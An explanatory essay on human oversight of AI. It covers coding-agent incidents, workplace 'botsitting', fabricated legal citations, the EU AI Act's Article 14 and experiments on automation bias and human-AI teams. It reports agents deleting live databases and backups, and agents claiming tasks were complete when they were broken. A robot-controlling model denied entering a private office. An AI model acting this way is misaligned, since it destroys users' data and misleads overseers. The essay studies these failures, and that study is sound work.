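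Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", said it should never have been possible and did not blame his customer. Within days Replit began to separate test databases from live ones, made it easier to restore data and announced a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read a live database but cannot modify it. When an owner publishes a new version of an app, Replit flags any database change that could remove data, offers a trial on a copy and waits for approval. The owner still has to read the warning, but that is far more reasonable to ask than watching every command for nine days.

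Similar accidents have happened since. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by the company founder lifeof_jer that was copied to a FreeBSD forum, describes how an agent in another coding tool, Cursor, wiped his company's live database and its backups with one command to a hosting company. The post gives only his side. If the deletion took nine seconds, as he says, nobody had time to notice and step in, so only limits set beforehand could have helped.

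### Botsitting

Office workers also spend a lot of time checking AI. For *The Work AI Index 2026*, Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,000 people who do most of their work on a computer, half of them in the United States and the rest in Britain and Australia. Respondents estimated that they spent 6.4 hours a week making AI usable, which the report calls "botsitting". They spent 2.3 of those hours giving the AI information it lacked, 2.2 checking its output, 1.7 fixing its mistakes, and the rest cleaning up and switching between tools. The total was slightly more than the time they spent using AI to produce anything.

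The survey comes from an institute run by Glean, a company that sells workplace AI. Glean's press release, *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), recommends AI that can draw on a company's own information, as Glean's product does. The survey's co-authors include academics at seven universities, and the researchers disclose that their sample leans towards technology firms and heavy users of AI. The botsitting hours are respondents' own estimates from the winter of 2025–26. The same people said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but subtracting the botsitting hours from that figure would be rash, because some respondents had probably already allowed for them.

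Workers who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40 percent of their AI time botsitting, compared with 33 percent for those who got the least from AI. Careful checking may be one reason for the improvements they reported.

The survey's most quoted figure is that 69 percent of AI users engage in "botshitting", or passing on AI work that they have not checked or cannot defend. That figure includes people who used tools their employer had not approved, which is a different failing. The more worrying findings are that 41 percent sometimes deliver AI-generated work they could not explain if asked, and 12 percent knowingly pass on output they believe is wrong. Some 28 percent have blamed AI for their own mistakes. This reverses Elish's moral crumple zone, because the machine takes the blame for a person. A colleague or customer may then have nobody to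 complain to.

Other research describes work that a survey of hours can easily miss. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Kocaballi and colleagues, 2025) gives an insider's account of getting a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to work within an organisation. This meant working around office politics as well as technical limits. The workaround succeeded, but as an unofficial "shadow" system it also hid the labour that kept the model useful. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (Çögenli, 2026) discusses a founder without technical training who designed a mobile app with an AI assistant over 843 conversational turns. Because the assistant's memory was limited, the founder had to keep re-establishing where the project stood. One analysis of the conversation calls this "continuity labour".

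### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, complete with names, dates and quotations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger sued an airline over an injured knee, and his lawyers filed a brief that relied on six decisions ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers could not find them. When the court asked for copies, the passenger's lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had also generated. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes.

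Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the real judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He saw nothing wrong in principle with lawyers using a reliable AI tool. He faulted the two lawyers for failing to check the cases, and above all for standing by the fake opinions after the court had raised doubts.

Invented citations continued to appear in court filings after the ruling. A public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had passed 500 cases worldwide by November 2025 and has grown since. Many of them involve people without a lawyer, who may have no training in legal research and no subscription to a legal database. Courts can reject these citations without judging the people who filed them as harshly as they would a lawyer. It would be even less reasonable to expect customers to verify information about prices from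 a company's own chatbot, which was roughly Air Canada's position in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

It is fair, though, to blame lawyers who don't check a chatbot's citations. Looking up six citations takes perhaps an hour. American lawyers who sign a court filing certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into it, and they can ask for more time if they need it. In 2023 a lawyer might have claimed not to know what chatbots do, but few could claim that now.

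The software's makers may share the fault. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, linked reported incidents in legal work to AI that was more "imaginative" than workers wanted. They suggest that developers may be responsible for about three-quarters of such mismatches across all the industries studied. But they inferred this from the preferences of 197 developers who had not necessarily built the systems involved. Even if they are right, a lawyer who files invented cases without reading them can be at fault along with the company that sold the research tool.

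### Answering for more than one can read

A developer who approves an agent's code puts their name to it, as a lawyer does when signing a brief. But the lawyer had six cases to look up, while the developer may have thousands of lines to read each day. If the employer plans on that pace, the developer is answerable for more code than anyone could review. Their approval then creates an "appearance of assurance", a phrase from *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for abolishing the practice.

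People in charge have long answered for work they haven't checked themselves. A newspaper editor does not check every fact in the paper, and a surgeon trusts others to sterilise the instruments. Editors can work this way because they know which reporters are careful and can hold a story until they are satisfied. Reporters can also lose their jobs for making things up, and they will often say when a story is shaky. Agents are less dependable about disclosing problems in their work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41 percent of developers said that agents often reported a task as complete when parts were missing or broken.

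Developers who control how much work they accept can still work somewhat like editors. They can read the riskiest parts closely, sample the rest and turn work away when they fall behind. It is then fair to hold them responsible for choosing a sensible way to check, though not for every line. If the employer sets the pace and the developer cannot slow it, the employer should answer for the errors the developer misses. A developer who freely takes on five agents at once and approves whatever they produce has much less of an excuse.

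Supervising agents also wears people down. Half of the developers in the survey said agents reduced their workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. Developers who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other things were more likely to say agents had made their job less satisfying. So an employer who looks only at hours saved will underestimate how demanding the checking is.

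### Will better models and automated tests remove the burden?

*The End of Code Review* argues that agents can now check code well enough to make human review redundant. It also argues that the present arrangement, in which agents write code and people must approve it, is unstable because reviewers become the next bottleneck. This view has considerable merit because automated tests can run thousands of checks in minutes without lapses in attention, and human reviewers miss many faults in code written by other people.

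Better models can still lead to more faults, because people use them to produce more. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month and 4 percent contain a serious fault. If agents raise the number of changes to 800 and cut the fault rate to 1 percent, the team has eight serious faults a month instead of four. The rate would have to fall to half a percent to keep the total at four.

Automated reviewers can also create more work for people. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *CR-Bench* that agents told to catch every hidden problem could raise many false alarms, so a developer may face the same problem as a nurse with too many sepsis alerts. The study was preliminary and covered only two models, and newer ones may do better. Tests pose a harder problem because they check only what somebody thought to specify. If an agent misunderstands a request and then writes both the code and the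 tests, the code may pass every test and still do the wrong thing.

Testing the code would not have prevented the damage at Amazon or Replit either, because the harm came from what the agents did while they worked. If serious mistakes become rare, the people who approve agents' actions will have even less reason to expect one, the difficulty Bainbridge saw in control rooms.

For routine changes that are easy to undo, *The End of Code Review* is probably right, or soon will be. A company that follows the paper's advice should stop asking developers to approve code it knows they have no time to read. The managers who decided nobody needed to read the code would then have to answer for that decision.

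## Laws that require a person to check the machine

Companies that use coding agents can mostly decide how much of the code a person reads. But in hiring, lending, policing and welfare, lawmakers increasingly require someone to oversee the software and step in when it goes wrong, which makes compensating work a legal duty. The best-known rule of this kind is Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act.

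### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. They include software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or helps decide who receives public benefits, as well as AI that keeps products such as lifts and medical devices safe. Cars and aircraft mostly come under separate safety laws. In the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system, and the "deployer" is the employer, bank or public office that uses it.

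*Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name. They must also be able to reject or reverse a result, decide not to use the system in a particular case, and halt it with a stop button or similar control that leaves it in a safe state.

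The rule is stricter for software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border control and asylum offices, where a false match can do some of the worst harm.

The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it and alert the authorities if it appears dangerous. However, neither article limits how many decisions one overseer may handle, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

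These duties fall on the organisations, and the Act does not make an individual overseer liable for missing an error. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that lawmakers focused on the provider and neglected design and working context as causes of automation bias, and that a duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce.

Organisations do not have to comply yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a week earlier and postponed them. EU lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national supervisors were behind schedule.

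| System | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Used in listed fields such as hiring, credit and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly |
| Already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A private bank that starts using a credit-scoring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without meeting Article 14. The Omnibus also softened a separate duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations now only have to take measures to support staff in learning about it.

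### The case for requiring a person

Software applies rules or patterns fixed in advance, and people's lives do not always fit them. Suppose a benefits system stops a woman's payments because she missed an appointment while in hospital. The software may have no way to record the reason, but a clerk who reads her letter can restore the payments. Green (2021) criticises oversight rules in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* but takes this reason for them seriously. People expect judges and social workers to respond to individual circumstances, and the legitimacy of such officials rests partly on that flexibility. They can also give reasons for a decision, which the person affected can dispute.

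A legal requirement also prevents an organisation from saving money by removing the last person who could object, and it can strengthen that person's position. Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse, had to disobey a colleague to refuse an order based on a sepsis alert. If the law required his hospital to give nurses authority to disregard alerts, the hospital would find it harder to discipline a nurse who did.

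Oversight can be worth having even if it misses many errors. If a system wrongly cuts off 1,000 families and overseers catch 400 of the mistakes, 400 families keep their income. Some evidence suggests that experienced staff can catch such mistakes. Green cites an evaluation which found that staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate.

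### Green's two objections

Green examined 41 laws, court rulings, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction an organisation can get round by having someone click "approve". Another 14 emphasise that officials can disagree with the software. Only seven ask for "meaningful" oversight, and none defines it precisely.

His first objection is that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. Police in London judged three times as many face-recognition matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often departed from the software's advice, but in harmful ways. They detained defendants it had recommended for release, and they were often harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining how the software reached its answer has not reliably helped either, and in some studies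 it made people trust wrong answers more.

Green's second objection is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, in sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against errors and bias. It then upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same sentence without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because judges have no reason to consult the score unless it may change a sentence, and in that case their discretion has to be a real protection against its flaws.

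Oversight rules can also shift blame from the institution that uses a machine to the person who checks it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective faced discipline. The detective should have investigated further, but the department had chosen to use software that it knew was wrong 96 percent of the time, as the chief had already admitted.

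The second objection is convincing. If officials would not trust a system without a person to correct it, they need evidence that the person can correct it. Green would require public agencies to justify each system in writing, with this evidence, and to win public approval before using it.

The first objection is too sweeping. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that nobody can verify at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. But a clerk who checks whether a benefits system has recorded the right income can look at a payslip. People may be good at overseeing decisions they can check in this way, even if they are poor at overseeing predictions.

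### The MABA-MABA trap

Lawmakers who add a person to an automated system usually hope to combine the machine's consistency with the person's judgement. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this the MABA-MABA trap, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The psychologist Paul Fitts drew up the first such list in 1951, for air traffic control. In his list, machines were better at routine, repetitive tasks and humans at improvising.

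These lists contain some truth, but the strengths do not simply add up. A slow reviewer can cancel out a computer's speed, for example, while that speed leaves the reviewer no time for judgement. A person and a machine together can also fail in ways that neither would alone. In 2017 the captain of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* switched a new navigation system to manual mode because it had been making errors. This gave people more control, as a simple oversight rule would recommend, but the captain did not know that it also removed several safeguards and let crew members transfer control of the ship without realising it. The destroyer hit another vessel and ten sailors died.

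Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to regulate the person and the machine as one system, and to specify what the person is there for. An overseer might correct errors, slow down a process that is moving too fast, give the person affected a dignified hearing, or take the legal blame. Someone who is bad at one of these jobs may be good at another. For example, a judge who cannot tell when a risk score is wrong can still listen to the defendant. Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which leaves the deployer to work out which of these jobs its overseers should do.

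### How often people catch errors

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six tasks with a coding agent, and in two of them the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks did not detect. The researchers told participants beforehand that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

Participants fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent. In 79 percent of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent and beginners 17 percent, although these groups had only seven and six members. People who found the mistake spent about 11 minutes on the task, compared with six for those who missed it.

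Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, telling overseers about automation bias once will achieve little. Feedback may do more, since the share of hidden mistakes participants fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent when, after the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had performed.

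*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's own research centre, had a less encouraging result. The researchers recruited 1,411 bank and personnel staff in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant for a job or loan from each of 12 pairs. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had an AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight the AI gave to each characteristic.

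Gaudeul and colleagues found that the staff were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and did so in 55 percent of cases for both. Tossing a coin would match the AI's choice about half the time, so this is hardly blind obedience. But the warning should have made people trust the discriminatory AI less, and it did not. The European Commission (2025) itself concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

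These staff may have noticed the bias. The researchers paid them according to how well their chosen applicants performed, and the discriminatory AI predicted performance somewhat better than the fair one. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Training them to recognise bias would not remove that conflict, but an employer could remove it by changing what it rewards.

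Overseers can also reject correct results. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44 percent of the errors researchers had planted and with 10 percent of the correct ratings. Suppose overseers who disagree at the same rates check 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, 50 of them wrong, and reverse every one they disagree with. They correct 22 errors but reverse 95 correct decisions, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 123.

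In general, if *e* is the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of errors that the overseer catches and *f* the share of correct decisions that the overseer reverses, oversight reduces the total number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

With these figures, the machine would have to be wrong more than about 18.5 percent of the time. This helps explain why Green finds that overriding software often makes matters worse, and why the problem grows as software improves. But the formula treats all errors as equally bad. If overseers can only overturn refusals, for instance, their mistakes will cost the welfare office money but will not leave anyone without food. Overseers can also send doubtful cases for a second check instead of reversing them. The 95 false alarms would then take time but create no new errors.

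### Who feels responsible, and whom others blame

Some designers help overseers by hiding options that the software classifies as unsafe. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. In a simulation, 274 people supervised a delivery drone through ten emergencies. They had seven seconds to choose an action, and the software offered them six, four, two or one. The options always included the right action, except in the last emergency, when the drone crashed whatever they did.

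People who had only one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did. Whether the others had two, four or six options made no difference. The people with one option also made the best decisions in the earlier emergencies, while cutting the options from six to two did not detectably improve decisions. So the design that prevented the most crashes was also the one in which overseers contributed least, since they could reject the single option but seldom did. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might add a pointless second option to make overseers feel responsible, and argue that this should not count as oversight under the AI Act.

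The drone study measured how people judged themselves. In the 2026 study *In the loop, out of sync*, 780 people read about a patient who died after a hospital's AI system wrongly gave them low priority. In some versions, a nurse had to authorise each decision, which researchers call being "in the loop". In others, the nurse intervened only when necessary ("on the loop") or had no control once the system was running ("out of the loop").

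Readers held the nurse about equally responsible in the loop and on the loop, although a nurse on the loop has much less to do with any one decision. Their ratings were very different when the nurse was out of the loop. They presumably blamed the nurse much less in that case, since the researchers conclude that people care a great deal about how close the nurse is to the operation.

A second experiment varied how well the hospital had designed the system, including whether responsibility for its behaviour could be traced to someone who understood it. Poor design changed how people judged the board and the technical staff, and the researchers say it moved blame up the hierarchy. It made no detectable difference to how people judged the nurse, so they did not treat the managers' failings as an excuse for her or him.

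People can also blame a worker more when the worker's teammate is an AI rather than another human. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, gave about 1,800 people stories about a two-member team that mishandled bank loans, without making clear which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, people held a human worker 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI. This held even when they imagined themselves as the worker. They seem to have seen the AI as less free to act differently.

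These results support Elish's moral crumple zone only under some conditions. People readily blame an overseer who has a visible part in the decision, especially when it is unclear what went wrong, and they do not excuse that person when the system was badly designed. But they blame the overseer much less when that person is plainly out of the loop, and they also blame managers for bad design. None of the experiments tested whether people would still blame a nurse who had ten seconds for each patient and no access to the records, which would be the clearest case of a crumple zone. The experiments also measured the opinions of people reading stories or playing a simulation, while real juries hear more evidence. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* gave the carmaker a third of the fault.

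### Britain's protection for the person in the driving seat

Lawmakers can also exempt a machine's user from responsibility for what it does. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for cars that the government has authorised as self-driving. While such a car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", and prosecutors cannot charge them with offences that arise from how it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. Instead, the company responsible for the car's authorisation is accountable to the regulator for its driving. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and keeps other duties, such as having insurance.

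A car qualifies under the Act only if it can drive safely without a person watching the road and ready to intervene, so the Act does not protect drivers who use supervised systems such as Tesla's. This is a sensible requirement, because a company that relies on a driver's constant attention cannot also claim that its car drives itself. The Act also makes it an offence to use marketing that could mislead people into thinking an ordinary car can drive itself.

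The person may still have to take over if the car asks them to, and their immunity then lasts only until the time allowed for the handover runs out. The Act requires the request to be noticeable and to leave enough time, and the car must be able to deal safely with a person who does not respond.

Most of this protection depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, with trials of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. On that timetable, drivers cannot rely on the immunity yet.

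### The customer who trusted a chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal reached a similar result without any special law on AI. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him that he could buy a ticket at once and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused his claim because it did not give the reduction after travel, as another page on its website stated.

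As the tribunal understood it, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own answers. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule through a link in the chatbot's reply. The tribunal rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was less accurate than another. It ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

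The ruling came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, and it does not bind other courts. But its reasoning is persuasive. Air Canada could test its chatbot against its own fare rules, while Moffatt had no reason to check the airline's answer. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* were in a different position because checking citations was part of their job. A customer who tricks a chatbot into offering a ticket for one dollar should not be able to rely on its answer either.

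### When a duty to oversee protects people

A duty to oversee a machine is most likely to protect people when the overseer can check its output against other information, as a clerk can with a payslip or a recruiter can after meeting the applicant. A judge who has only a risk score cannot do this. The overseer also needs enough time. An official who must approve 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is enough to read the software's recommendation but rarely the claimant's letters.

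A right to appeal to a person can help where routine checking fails, because the person affected brings information that the software and a hurried overseer lacked. The woman in hospital can explain why she missed her appointment. But Green notes that the harm has already happened by the time someone appeals, and that many people do not know how to appeal. A right to appeal is therefore a poor justification for running a system that makes frequent mistakes.

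A legal duty to have a person oversee a system mainly supplies someone to blame when an organisation needs that person's approval to make the system lawful but has no evidence that they can catch its errors. Article 14 of the EU AI Act could lead to this or to real oversight. It requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", which gives regulators grounds to ask how many errors the overseers actually catch, and under what conditions. If regulators accept a training certificate and a stop button instead, an employer could comply and still leave its overseer with an impossible job. An employer that has never measured what its overseers catch should not be able to defend itself by pointing out that one of them approved the decision.

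## Are the limits of machines permanent?

Laws that require a person to oversee a machine usually have no end date. They make sense in the long run only if machines keep needing help and people remain the best ones to give it. This assumption combines three claims: that engineers can never build some human abilities into machines, that every system has operating limits at any given time, and that people must always deal with whatever lies beyond those limits. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a pocket calculator will never be able to show a number too long for its screen, but it doesn't need a person to supervise it.

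### Knowledge that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s on, argued that experts know more than they can put into rules. AI researchers later interviewed specialists, such as doctors, and tried to turn their knowledge into programs. None of these programs performed as well as a human expert, according to *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a column in Communications of the ACM that sides with Dreyfus. He thought the failure was inevitable because experts often don't follow rules, and even when they can state one, they can't say how they know it applies to the case in front of them. A second rule for when to use the first does not help, because someone then has to know when the second rule applies.

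The sociologist Harry Collins traces this unwritten, or tacit, knowledge to the groups in which people learn it. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) argues that children learn what counts as true from a few trusted people before they can read. A language model starts instead with the internet, where sound and worthless opinions look much the same.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give an example from the early days of one type of gas laser. Scientists who built it from the circuit diagram naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the electrode too long for the laser to work. Those who had spent time with a group that had a working laser copied the group's practice of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode. This kept the wire short, even if they did not know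 that its length mattered.

Collins also once sent some gravitational wave physicists a competently written paper by a physics professor who rejected their methods. They chose not to study it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal and because the paper seemed typical of cranks. Physicists learn to make such judgements largely by talking to each other in small groups, and language models have no access to those conversations. By the time the knowledge reaches print, researchers have moved on to newer work. Collins and Thorne therefore predict that language models will not exceed human understanding. They accept that the models can search the literature as well as a doctoral student, but do not think they match one at original thought.

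In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) make a similar argument about soldiers. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss that he is bathing, a detail that might make a person hesitate to shoot. They call the human ability to notice what matters in such a situation "uncodifiable" and reason that if anyone could codify it, engineers would probably have built it into machines already.

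That reasoning is weak. In 1990 it would have ruled out a machine ever writing a decent essay. It also assumes that engineers must write an ability down before a machine can have it. Dreyfus's argument works well against programs made of handwritten rules, but neural networks learn from examples, without anyone having to state the rules. Wood and Rebera describe people acquiring good judgement in a similar way, through practice rather than written rules. A machine might still be unable to acquire good judgement, but the lack of written rules would not be the reason.

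### Predictions that have failed

Dreyfus became notorious for predicting that no computer would beat a grandmaster at chess. Collins calls him "not as wrong as it appears", because nobody at the time expected that computers could win just by calculating a little further ahead. This is a fair defence of Dreyfus, but it also shows that such predictions are weak because they depend on what people currently believe a task requires.

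The column in Communications of the ACM concluded that neural networks were unlikely to perform at the level of human experts. That prediction has failed in mathematics, where AI has solved some of the most famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

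Collins and Thorne could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, like chess. They expected machines to do well in sciences where researchers agree so completely that progress consists of solving set puzzles. But producing a new construction that specialists had failed to find for years is hard to describe as a literature search.

Forecasting is a better test of Dreyfus's point about relevance, because a question about next month's election does not come with a list of the facts that matter. In summer 2026, ten professional forecasters for the website Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The latest gap could easily be due to chance, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

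The forecaster de Neufville doubted in 2025 that language models could compete with the best humans, but he now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). He works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus results support him. Another comparison, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, is more open to dispute. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human predictions in it date from 2024, and the institute itself warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. Metaculus avoids this problem by using new human forecasts.

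These successes do not prove that AI has the physicists' tacit knowledge. *Grading the Unspoken* (2026) points out that standard tests mostly reward explicit reasoning and correct results. It proposes grading models on whether they can reconstruct the steps that experts in quantum field theory leave out.

But Collins and Thorne's argument is mainly about access. They concede that critics had declared most of AI's breakthroughs impossible. They also accept that a model able to follow speech might pick up tacit knowledge from a group of physicists, though it would first need something like a general apprenticeship in physics. The barrier is not permanent if engineers could remove it by letting a model learn from the right conversations in the right order.

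### Why every system still has limits

In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, the systems engineer David Woods (2018) assumes nothing about what machines can learn. He starts from the premises that every system has finite resources and that the world keeps changing. Designers can prepare a system only for events that they can imagine and have the resources to prepare for. Sooner or later, something happens that does not fit their assumptions. Woods calls this "model surprise", as distinct from a rare event that they planned for. For example, a hospital may keep ten spare beds for a bad winter. If a new disease then requires patients to stay in separate rooms, the hospital has to count rooms instead of beds.

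A system can also fail because it runs out of capacity to respond, as happened during the San Francisco blackout, when Waymo's cars sent more requests than its remote helpers could answer.

The limits move as conditions change, and Woods finds that the people in charge are easily overconfident about where those limits are. One reason is that staff notice trouble coming and adjust, so the system looks sturdier than it is. Managers may then cut the spare time or staff that made those adjustments possible.

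*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of change that can make a trained system fail. A hospital that uses a sepsis tool might start to admit much older patients, or sepsis might become more common. Doctors might begin to order blood cultures for everyone, so that an order no longer suggested an infection. Somebody might falsify records to avoid an alert. A narrow system cannot adapt to any of these changes on its own, so people have to notice them and update it. A system that learned during use would need less of this help. But it would still have limited data about a changing world, and its makers would find its behaviour harder to predict, as Matthias warned.

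Current robots can perform worse in unfamiliar conditions. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, keeping only the notes and code it has written, then attempts it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

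Good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another either. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they only had to respond to a written description, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. One of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so these figures do not estimate how often such failures would happen in a real home or office. But the denials suggest that a supervisor cannot always find out what a robot did by asking it.

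Models also differ greatly in how often they respond "I don't know" instead of guessing. In autumn 2026 Artificial Analysis tested this with factual questions. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 percent, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4 percent. Users can see what they need to check when a model responds "I don't know", but not when it guesses confidently. Since the rates differ so much, developers can probably reduce frequent guessing.

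Some limits are shrinking quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five tests of robot control. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, then to 43 percent in three months. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

The evidence supports Woods, but we cannot tell from his argument how much the remaining limits matter. A system might encounter an event outside its model every hour or once in thirty years. The argument also applies to people, who have finite attention and outdated assumptions, so a person will not necessarily do better than the machine in a situation neither was prepared for.

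### Do people and AI do better together?

The Communications of the ACM column argues that nothing is better than a human expert with a competent machine. Its main example is freestyle chess, in which good players with chess programs often beat a program playing alone. Experiments with AI show that the claim does not always hold.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) update their 2024 review. The older review combined 106 experiments, mostly with AI that made predictions or classifications. The new one covers 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Both measure the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. A result of 0.5 for teams means that the average team does better than about 69 percent of people working alone, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

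| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. This shortfall was larger in the 2026 review than in the other, though the difference could be due to chance.

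Whether a person and an AI do better together than alone depends largely on which of them is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out this pattern in the 2024 review. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team fell 0.54 short of it. In one medical experiment, doctors who used GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for doctors without it and 92 percent for GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 is now far behind the leading models. A person who is worse than an AI at a task will often struggle to tell which of its answers to reject.

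The average includes some successes. In the 2024 review, teams made worse decisions than the better partner did alone, but they created better content. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. In the 2026 review, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI systems that were each correct 66 percent of the time. People were more likely to beat both the AI's score and their own unaided score when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was correct.

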